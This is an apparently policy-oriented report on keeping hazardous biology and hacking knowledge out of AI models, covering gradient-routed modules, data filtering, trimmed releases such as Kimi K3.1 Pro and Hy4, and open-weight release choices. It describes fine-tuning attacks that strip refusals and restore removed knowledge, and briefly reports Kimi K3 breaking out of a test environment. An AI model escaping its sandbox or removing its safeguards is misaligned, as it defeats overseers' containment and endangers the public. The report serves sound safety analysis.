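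The results were less clear-cut in a test closer to real hazards, in which the researchers routed 20 virology-related words in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the model's error on ordinary web text at least as much as on text related to biological weapons, and the model needed a short round of further training to recover. After that training and retraining on two hazardous examples, its error was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on the weapons-related text and 0.03 higher on web text.

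In December 2025, *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced selective gradient masking (SGTM), a more precise version of an earlier method that cut off part of the backward calculation and so disturbed the learning of other weights. SGTM completes the calculation, then discards only the changes to weights outside the reserved set. For a sample of clearly harmless text, it also switches off the reserved weights so that the model learns to work without them.

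The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model was worse at biology than models trained with either of two filters, including a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It took 350 steps of further training to recover its biology knowledge, the same as with the strict filter, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

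A second experiment measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text leaks into the rest of the model. The researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, intending to remove its Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. If the researchers had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish before training, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous virology is from harmless virology, so leakage would probably be worse for a real hazard.

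### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects at once. Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM works on these blocks in four steps, shown here with the settings for a model of 800 million parameters:

1. Before training, the developer adds one small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each hazardous subject. The main block has 6,400 neurons and each module has 640.
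2. When the model trains on general text, the main weights make the prediction and learn from it. In a fifth of these batches, one module chosen at random also takes part and learns, so that the model works well with or without modules.
3. When the model trains on virology text, the main weights and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from it, but the main weights learn from only about half of these batches. The other modules stay off.
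4. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

The output of a layer's neurons is therefore

output = main(*x*) + *m*₁ × virology(*x*) + *m*₂ × cyber(*x*) + …

where *x* is the input and each *m* is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the third step by describing the main weights as frozen on hazardous text. Freezing them completely gives the cleanest separation, but it weakens the model when the module is present, because knowledge in the main weights helps the module. Letting them learn from every batch would put much of the hazardous knowledge in the main weights, where the developer cannot delete it. The developer has to choose a compromise between these two settings before training.

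### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most results as compute ratios, measured against an ordinary model (the baseline) trained on all the data:

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the modified model's error ÷ baseline steps in the full run

Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and the modified model, with its virology module deleted, predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 60,000 steps. The modified model's compute ratio on virology is then 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for all the knowledge the developer keeps and 0 for all the knowledge it removes.

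The ratio never gets close to 0 in practice, because a model that has read no virology papers can still predict much of their grammar and ordinary vocabulary. A ratio of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 60% of its knowledge of viruses. The ratio also depends on how much the baseline learned. If the baseline read little virology, deleting the module can't make the modified model much worse than the baseline.

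### The experiments

The first experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million parameters. Four topics, including alien encounters, each had a module, and the other 44 served as general text. For comparison, the researchers trained separate models on filtered data, one for each combination of topics they wanted to imitate.

The experiments also included two other methods, LoRA and MaxEnt. LoRA trains a model on filtered data and then adds a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each removed subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens when it reads unwanted text, while protecting its performance on other text.

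The table shows the compute ratios. In the attack, the researchers trained each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

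GRAM nearly matched filtering on every measure and needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt looked acceptable before the attack, but the attack restored almost all the knowledge MaxEnt had removed. The researchers also gave the models the start of a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound. The GRAM model continued with a small alien in his yard when it had its alien module, and with tiny robots when the module was removed.

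The second experiment used real subjects. The researchers trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM and LoRA again nearly matched filtering, before and after an attack that used about half a million tokens per subject. The attack reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. This agrees with Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, and extends it to another method.

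GRAM's virology performance stayed the same when the researchers switched on all four modules, while LoRA's performance fell in every subject when they switched on all four adapters. Four modules that work independently give 16 possible versions of a model, and filtering would need 16 training runs to produce them all.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data to match. GRAM's results were similar to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the baseline on removed subjects and closed less of that gap after the attack.

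This is encouraging, but the attack always used the same half-million tokens. That was about a fifth of the text the smallest model would have been trained on for each subject, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Some of the improvement probably comes from the attack getting weaker relative to the model. EleutherAI's attack on its filtered models used nearly 600 times as much text. Larger models also still predict the removed subjects better than smaller ones do, which the compute ratio doesn't show because it compares each model only with a baseline of its own size.

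In the last experiment, the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general text and had a compute ratio of 0.85 on removed subjects. GRAM let the main weights and all the modules learn from unlabelled text and reached 0.60, with slightly lower general performance (0.96 compared with 0.99). Absorption probably explains GRAM's lower ratio, although Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

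This matters to developers because no filter catches everything. But the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half resembled the unlabelled half. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of document, such as those that contain hazardous facts in a language or format it handles poorly. A module that learned from scientific papers may absorb less from such documents.

### What a developer still has to choose in advance

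| Choice | Latest time to make it |
|---|---|
| Which subjects get a module | Before pretraining |
| Which text belongs to each subject | Before the model trains on that text |
| How large the modules are and how often the main weights learn from hazardous text | Before pretraining |
| Whether to delete a module | After testing, but before publishing the weights |
| Which users get a version with the module | Any time, if the weights stay closed |

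A developer that uses modules must still predict, before training, which subjects might become dangerous. This is easier than also predicting how capable the model will be, which tests can measure later. Most safety frameworks already include the main candidates, such as biological weapons and hacking. A developer can also divide a subject finely. In the story models, the separation still held with 20 topics, although it weakened a little. If a danger appears in a subject without a module, the developer must use unlearning or retraining instead.

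Modules do not save the cost of labelling, because the developer needs much the same classifier as it would for a filter. The saving comes from keeping useful knowledge when the model turns out to be safe. Let *V* be the value of the ability that filtering would remove, *M* the extra cost of training with modules, and *p* the chance that tests reveal a danger. If deleting a module works as well as filtering, modules are cheaper when

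*M* < (1 − *p*) × *V*

In the earlier invented example, a biology filter removed ability worth 3.6% of the cost of the run. With a *p* of 10%, modules are worth using if they add less than about 3.2% to that cost. SGTM's penalty of 5% to 6% would be too high, but GRAM's may be lower, since its 800-million-parameter models performed close to the baseline on general tasks. A closed-weight developer gains more than the formula shows, because it can keep the module for vetted scientists even when the tests reveal a danger.

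Waiting to delete the module is less valuable for an open-weight developer, because nobody can remove it from downloaded copies if a danger appears after publication. If the developer is mainly worried about such a danger, it should delete the module before publication, regardless of the test results, and keep the complete model private.

### What nobody has shown yet

GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, and the method would complicate an already complicated training process. Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, which is a poor guide to hacking ability. It may also be impossible for any module to separate hacking from ordinary programming.

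The greatest uncertainty is how well GRAM works in the later stages of training. Roland and colleagues did not test it with instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, or with reinforcement learning (RL). Ai2, the institute behind Olmo 3, found that a related method, FlexOlmo, worked in pretraining but not afterwards. FlexOlmo trains a separate group of neurons for each subject and freezes the shared layers, but new output formats, ways of reasoning and safety rules required changes to the shared weights. If RL on laboratory problems changes the main weights of a GRAM model in the same way, deleting the virology module would leave some of the new skill behind.

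Cloud and colleagues applied gradient routing to RL, but only to an agent moving around a grid of 25 squares. They trained one module to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, then used the diamond module alone. The agent learned to seek diamonds reasonably well even when the researchers could check the result on only 1% of the squares. A language model practising thousands of different tasks is much harder, because most tasks use many skills at once.

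A developer could avoid the problem by deleting the module from the pretrained model and repeating the later stages without it. Under the earlier assumptions, this would take 20% of the run's computation and two more months, for a total cost of about 30%, compared with about 132% for retraining from scratch. But if *p* is 10%, repeating the later stages adds 3% to the expected cost of modules, which eliminates nearly all of their advantage over a filter in the biology example.

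Roland and colleagues also published their post on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether GRAM would still help once models can learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. A reply argued that it would, because a closed-weight developer could watch for users supplying large amounts of virology material, and a model without the knowledge would need much more computation to rebuild it from documents each time.

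A model that reads documents in its prompt and then forgets them has to rebuild removed knowledge each time, but a model that learns continually would change its weights during use and have to rebuild it only once. The developer could keep labelling new text and routing it to the right module, but nobody has tested this over a long period of use. Once the weights are published, the developer can't label new text or monitor users, so deleting a module, like filtering the training data, protects only until someone trains the model on the missing subject.

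## Choices left in mid-training and reinforcement learning

A developer can delete a module only if it built one into the model before pretraining. With an ordinary pretrained model, the developer can still choose the text for mid-training and the tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). How much danger those choices can prevent depends on what the model has already learned and what it has yet to learn.

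### Facts from text and skills from practice

Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, credits pretraining and mid-training with the model's broad knowledge, and RL with its ability to reason step by step and use outside tools. Hacking relies heavily on the skills learned in RL. To build an exploit, which is a working attack on a software flaw, an AI agent has to read the program, find an input that triggers the flaw, and get past the protections around it. Many attempts fail, so the agent must read the error messages, change its code and try again. Online accounts of attacks usually describe only the finished version. RL lets the model practise recovering from failures, and a program can score each attempt by checking whether the attack worked. Laboratory procedures take longer to check, which makes practical biology harder to teach this way.

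The best evidence that models learn hacking late in training comes from pairs of models with the same pretrained base. Z.AI attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvements over GLM-5.2, including better hacking, to post-training. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 mainly by adding much more RL, and the new model solved 81.0% of tasks on the company's exploit test, up from 33.3%.

Ordinary tool use improved too. Agent Arena rates models on real users' sessions. K3 scored 4.5% below the average model there at running computer commands reliably, and K3.1 Pro scored 7.9% above it, according to the Chinese technology news site ITHome. RL may not explain the whole gain, because Moonshot AI also replaced some of the layers that relate tokens to one another.

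Models seem to learn most of their factual biology in pretraining, which supplies far more text than mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues used about 60 times as many tokens to pretrain Olmo 3 as they used in mid-training. EleutherAI's models never went through RL, but the one trained on unfiltered text still scored well above chance on questions related to biological weapons. Models trained on filtered text had much less of that knowledge. EleutherAI filtered the mid-training text as well as the pretraining text, so its results do not show how much each stage contributed.

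The division is not strict. A hacker needs facts too, and a biologist needs practice in working out why an experiment failed. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further on specialist biology data, it improved on many biology tests, so late training can also raise biological ability.

### How Moonshot AI trimmed Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 5. The launch post on its Kimi site describes the model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

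Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot AI scaled up post-training. The company traced this to security-related text in the general mid-training data and security tasks among the RL tasks. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security tasks must have given it some direct practice.

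For the open release, Moonshot AI removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs programs on web servers. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code chosen by the model, with the software's usual protections switched on.

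A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model.

Moonshot AI's release principle, as quoted in The Indian Express, is to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the company compares the model with closed models that have been public for at least three months and says its model remains behind them. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

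### What the internal test can show

Most of the increase in hacking ability remained despite the cuts. Late training raised the score over K3 by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them, about five-sixths as much. The result is more favourable to Moonshot AI when measured by failure rate, which the cuts doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19.0% in the released model.

Moonshot AI has not published the test, but it appears to be small, judging by the scores. ITHome reprints the company's results, which also include 57.1% for GLM-5.3. The five scores match 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. A test with 42 tasks could produce the same scores only if all five models happened to solve an even number.

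If the test does have 21 tasks, the released model failed four and the version without the cuts failed two, while DeepSeek's lead is a single task. If the two versions were equally able and the six failures fell between them at random, the released model would have at least four of them about a third of the time. A rough calculation puts the true effect of the cuts anywhere from zero to about 30 percentage points. The rise from K3's seven tasks to 17 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

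Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, concludes that filtering slows gains in hacking ability but does not stop them if general coding ability keeps improving. Moonshot AI's test supports well the claim that gains continue. It is plausible that filtering slows them, because the model had less practice, but two tasks are weak evidence for this.

How much the cuts achieved also depends on the hazard threshold. If a developer refused to publish any model that solved more than half of these tasks, it would publish neither version. The cuts would change the decision only if the threshold lay between 81.0% and 90.5%.

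The effect of the cuts on useful ability is harder to determine. K3.1 Pro remained strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the results that ITHome reprints include no coding scores for the version without the cuts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the released model lost any ordinary programming skill along with those two tasks.

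### Public tests and the first outside results

Moonshot AI also reported scores on two public exploit tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table lists them alongside the internal test results. A dash means the company's published comparison has no score.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot AI's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 100% | 42.4% | – |
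| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 91.0% | 34.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 83.0% | 30.4% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | Not released | – | – | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | – | – | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 74.7% | 20.7% | 81.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54.4% | 15.0% | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | – | 33.3% |

On the public tests, K3.1 Pro is behind all three closed models and well ahead of GLM-5.3, which agrees with Moonshot AI's claim that it did not move the frontier. However, Maier warns that the company took its rivals' scores from leaderboards, other companies' publications and its own runs, so the test conditions may differ. The missing DeepSeek scores matter more, because the internal test is the only evidence in the table that another open model was already better at hacking, and that model probably led by one task.

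Since the weights came out, the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis has given K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity tests, according to Colville. It also found that the model, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, never refused a question on safety grounds. These results confirm that the released model is good at hacking, but they cannot show what the cuts achieved, because Artificial Analysis had no uncut version to compare it with.

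Moonshot AI's principle leaves a narrow margin. Colville notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was only three points ahead of K3.1 Pro on an important cyber benchmark. The comparison also doesn't account for access, since an open model can make attacks easier for many people even if a closed model, whose developer controls its use, scores higher.

K3.1 Pro adds less danger if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which attackers can already download, really is as good at hacking. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot AI could have made a stronger case by running DeepSeek's model on the public tests too. Official testing would also help, since NIST, the US standards agency, found K3 significantly behind the leading American models.

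The model is too large for most individuals to run. According to ITHome, its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, which is still far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Both criminal groups and the defenders Moonshot AI hopes to help could rent the necessary computers.

### Tencent's Hy4 and other trimmed models

On November 4, 2026, the Chinese company Tencent released Hy4, a model trained to help only with defensive security work. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the training covered finding software flaws and helping to fix them, but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists tested the model and found no sign of a higher risk that it would help people break into software. They also concluded that it could not make harmful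 biological experiments meaningfully easier.

Accounts differ on what Tencent removed. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, a shorter version of its story, says the company filtered out reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts to find a system's weaknesses). Xataka's *Tencent acaba de lanzar una nueva IA*, which also cites Tencent's statement, says Hy4 keeps knowledge of both for analysis. Tencent may have removed examples of attacks and kept examples of analysis. The distinction matters because defenders use reverse engineering to understand hostile code, as Hugging Face's staff did after the break-in, while attackers use it to look for flaws.

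It is also unclear at what stage of training Tencent made its cuts. Hy4 followed a preview version in August, and Xataka reports that the company credits the improvement to more extensive training. This would be consistent with cuts made in the later stages, but Tencent could also have filtered the pretraining corpus.

Tencent's tests cannot separate the effect of the cuts from the model's general weakness. In the company's own comparison on Terminal-Bench 4.0, Hy4 scored 44.4% and K3.1 Pro scored 66.8%. A model that struggles with ordinary programming tasks would probably be bad at hacking whatever its developer removed. Moonshot AI disclosed more by testing a version without the cuts. Tencent plans to publish Hy4's weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

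Other Chinese developers are moving in the same direction. Ding and Anderson report that recent Alibaba models also have weaker offensive abilities, and connect the trend to China's draft export controls on hacking technology. Colville writes that a DeepSeek researcher told a conference in early November that the company was considering whether to restrict some abilities. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

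Li's judgement is reasonable for a measure that takes little effort and is used alongside others, but it would be a poor reason to publish a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. Moonshot AI removed material at both late stages, kept the coding tasks that made the model useful, and still produced a model much better at hacking than K3. Reducing its hacking ability further would probably have meant cutting ordinary coding practice too.

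### How late choices shorten the forecast

When a developer chooses the RL tasks, the first serious tests may be only a month or two away, compared with four to nine months at the corpus freeze. At AISI's February rate, hacking ability grows by a factor of about 1.3 in two months and 3.8 in nine, so the forecast needs a much smaller safety margin at this stage.

The developer also has better evidence once pretraining is over. It can run a short round of RL on the real base model and measure the result, which a small trial run before pretraining could not show. It may also have a finished model from the same base to test. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* dates the announcement of K3 to mid-July, about three months before K3.1 Pro appeared. Moonshot AI could have tested K3 thoroughly before deciding how to train its successor.

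An average trend can still mislead a developer that suddenly spends much more on RL. K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many exploit tasks as K3 after about three months. It is safer to test checkpoints throughout RL and decide in advance what score will trigger a change. For example, a developer could commit to removing its security tasks or keeping the weights private once a checkpoint solves half of a fixed set of exploits. Moonshot AI noticed that hacking ability was rising as training scaled, which suggests regular testing can catch such a trend in time.

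Redoing the late stages is also much cheaper than repeating pretraining, but the advantage shrinks as developers spend more on RL. In the earlier example, repeating those stages cost about 30% as much as the run. If they took 40% of the computation instead of 20%, and repeating them and the tests took three months instead of two, the cost would rise to about 55%.

### What late choices cannot remove

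Leaving security text out of mid-training does not remove what the model learned from security text during pretraining. Moonshot AI's two versions both started from K3, which already solved a third of the exploit tasks, so the cuts could only limit how much further the model improved. To go below K3's level, Moonshot AI would have needed unlearning or a new pretraining run.

This limit matters most for biology. If a model was pretrained on thousands of virology papers, a careful choice of RL tasks may give it less practice in solving laboratory problems, but will not remove the facts it learned. A developer that filtered its pretraining corpus has to screen its mid-training text just as strictly, especially if that text emphasises science, as Microsoft AI's does.

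Someone who downloads the weights can also supply the practice that the developer left out. EleutherAI counted on a shortage of data in biology, but an attacker who wants to train a model to hack can use public software with known flaws and have a program score the attempts. RL on a model as large as K3.1 Pro would still be expensive, so this is mainly a danger from well-funded groups for now. Moonshot AI's version without the cuts completed two more tasks on the company's own test, out of what are probably 21, which gives a rough idea of what such groups might gain.

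## Releasing weights when a model proves more dangerous than expected

Even a developer that trims its late training data, as Moonshot AI did with K3.1 Pro, may find in its final tests that the model is close to a hazard threshold. If it had planned to publish the weights, it must decide whether to go ahead. If it changes its mind before publishing, it loses only some time and users.

### The options before publication

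The developer can publish the weights as planned, or delay while it tests or repairs the model. It can publish a smaller or altered version, or keep the weights private and let people use the model only through its own servers.

| Option | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish as planned | Users' dependence on one company, and the developer's loss of reputation and users | Every danger in the model, including those that others add through further training |
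| Delay | Dangers that better tests would find, and attacks on flaws that defenders could fix in the meantime | Dangers that the tests miss |
| Publish a smaller version | Misuse that needs the full model's ability | Misuse that the smaller model can support, by more people, because it is cheaper to run |
| Publish an altered version | Misuse that needs the removed knowledge or skill | Further training that restores it |
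| Offer hosted access only | Users who strip out safeguards, train the model further or avoid monitoring | Prompts that get past the safeguards, and theft of the weights |

Delaying a release can help defenders most in computer security. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI told organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

An example with invented numbers shows when a delay is worth its cost. As before, all amounts are percentages of the cost of the training run. Publishing is worth 50% to the developer, a dangerous release causes harm of 2,000%, and each month of delay costs 5%. The tests so far leave a 4% chance that someone could make the published model dangerous. If the value of keeping the weights private is set at zero, publishing at once is worth

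50% − 0.04 × 2,000% = −30%

so the developer should not do it. Now suppose that two more months of testing would reveal the danger, if there is one, three times out of four. The developer would then publish in 97% of cases, with a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model:

0.97 × 50% − 0.01 × 2,000% − 10% = 18.5%

Delay is now the best choice. But if the extra tests would reveal the danger only one time in four, the result is about −20%, and the developer should keep the weights private. Delaying for more tests is therefore worthwhile only if those tests are good at finding what an attacker could do with the weights.

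### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

In a 2026 study, RAND researchers found that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models was simple and cheap. A developer that counts refusals before release therefore learns little about how the model will behave once its weights are public.

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 after delaying the release for more safety tests, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Besides their biology attack on the model, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as good at hacking as they could.

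OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and with some tuning it kept its general ability. They then trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, with a web browser and a command line, and saved the hardest, professional challenges for the test. The gain on those was within the margin of error, though the biology training had helped considerably. Neither o3, the closed model used for comparison, nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

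An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of the challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably be noticed first.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the model stayed below the High threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

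Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have been too weak, because their datasets were small and their tools basic. They also did not restore the documents that OpenAI's filter for weapons-related text had removed, and they say that doing so might have improved the model further. This omission matters to a developer that relies on filtering, because an attacker would have good reason to restore those documents. The developer still has them, so it can run a stronger version of this attack than most outsiders could.

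A release test also has to allow for further training after release. Once K3's weights were public, another well-funded group could have attempted the kind of reinforcement learning that produced K3.1 Pro. A developer should therefore set the cutoff for open release well below the hazard threshold, with a wider margin for hacking than for laboratory work because hacking is easier to practise automatically.

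### Meta's change of course

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years. Muse Spark, released in early April 2026, was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that before safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities likely reached "high risk", meaning a release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, Meta acted because it could not rule out the danger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the warnings came "in the course of early training" (TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). In Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), he says Meta has many ways to reduce such risks in its own products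 but that doing so is much harder with an open model. Safety may not have been the only reason, since The Decoder notes that Meta also has to start earning back its heavy spending on AI.

Meta protected the hosted model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time. Only the refusals would have stayed with published weights. Meta did not test what would happen if someone trained the model further for harm, because its users could not get the weights. That was reasonable for a hosted product, but the April tests therefore could not show whether the weights were safe to publish.

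On October 15, 2026, Meta released downloadable weights for Muse Spark Open. According to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), Meta built it on Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the model. Mint (2026) reports that Meta gave it extra safety training because people can modify open models and run them independently. Meta says the model passed release criteria based on Meta's own safety framework.

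One possible reason Meta released in October the weights it had withheld in April is that the extra training had removed the model's dangerous abilities. If the training only taught the model to refuse more often, users could easily undo it and use the abilities that worried Meta in April.

Other companies had published strong models in the meantime, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so Meta may have judged that its own would add less danger. Muse Spark was also no longer Meta's best model. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta wants to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder private, and that Wang says the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, citing security and performance. Outsiders could better judge between these explanations if they could compare the April scores with results from a version trained as an attacker would train it.

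Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called it "quite dangerous" for other companies to train more advanced models without releasing them (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). He argues that if an AI can hack systems, everyone should be given an AI to protect their own. Hosted access to Muse Wonder fits that argument, because people can use a model without having its weights.

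In August, Meta also released a smaller model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, Meta trained it on Muse Spark's outputs. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that a new model trained this way does not inherit knowledge that the original hides. A developer could therefore leave hazardous subjects out of the outputs it uses for training, although the smaller model might still learn about them from other text.

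A model's small size is only temporary protection. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Outside tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 through its own servers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. During those 11 days, outsiders could test the model while Moonshot AI could still withhold it. UK AISI and CAISI, the UK and US government institutes, published their joint results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

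The institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. They also used "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, and with the strongest American models. A dash means the institutes did not report a figure in their text.

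| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in "The Last Ones" | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

K3 completed one attack, which shows that it can break into small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulation was easier than a real attack because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ding and Anderson add that K3 broke out of one of the UK institute's test environments, although it did not try to break into other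 companies' websites.

Moonshot AI then published the weights. Whether the results supported that decision depends on whether K3 is compared with closed or open models. It was far behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, the institutes' top-ranked open model in June, so publication gave attackers a better open model.

The 11 days allowed a useful but limited outside check. The institutes tested hacking but not biology, and the way Moonshot AI hosted the model meant they could run only a selection of tests. They also tested K3 only as Moonshot AI had trained it, though anyone with the weights could later train it further. A longer hosted period would give testers time to try further training themselves, if the developer gave them supervised access to the weights. The developer should also decide beforehand which results would make it cancel publication, because a company that has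 already announced a date will be reluctant to cancel.

### Alibaba keeps its largest model private

Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world, but on November 16, 2026, the company released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without the weights. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports that smaller models in the series will follow, and Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* says people will be able to download and modify them.

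According to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026), Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attacks and kept data on finding and fixing flaws. After pretraining, it added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

Kiến Thức reports that Alibaba's own evaluations found no evidence that the model would significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. If those evaluations are right, the model was not near a dangerous-capability threshold, and Alibaba had less reason to withhold it on safety grounds alone than it first appears.

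Money may explain the decision better. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became Alibaba's first major model without open weights, and links it to the company's goal of earning $100 billion from cloud services within five years. Alibaba has not followed this policy consistently, since Qwen4-Max's predecessor had downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. China's draft export controls, which could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models, may also have influenced the decision.

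Hosted access protects people from misuse whatever the developer's motive, but the motive affects how long the protection lasts. A company that withholds weights to earn more from its cloud service may publish them when competition changes, even if the model's abilities stay the same.

Alibaba's filter may matter more for the smaller open models than for Qwen4-Max, if the company trains them on the same filtered data.

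### When comparable weights are already public

Marginal risk matters for release as well as for filtering. A developer may argue that publishing a model near a threshold adds little risk when equally capable weights are already public. This was one of OpenAI's arguments for releasing gpt-oss.

The argument can reverse the decision. In the earlier example, publishing at once was worth −30% because a dangerous release would cause harm of 2,000%. If an equally capable model is already public and the new release would add only a tenth of that harm, publishing at once is then worth 50% − 0.04 × 200%, or 42%, while delaying two months is worth 36.5%. The developer's model and its test results are the same in both cases, so whether it decides correctly depends entirely on how well it has judged the other model.

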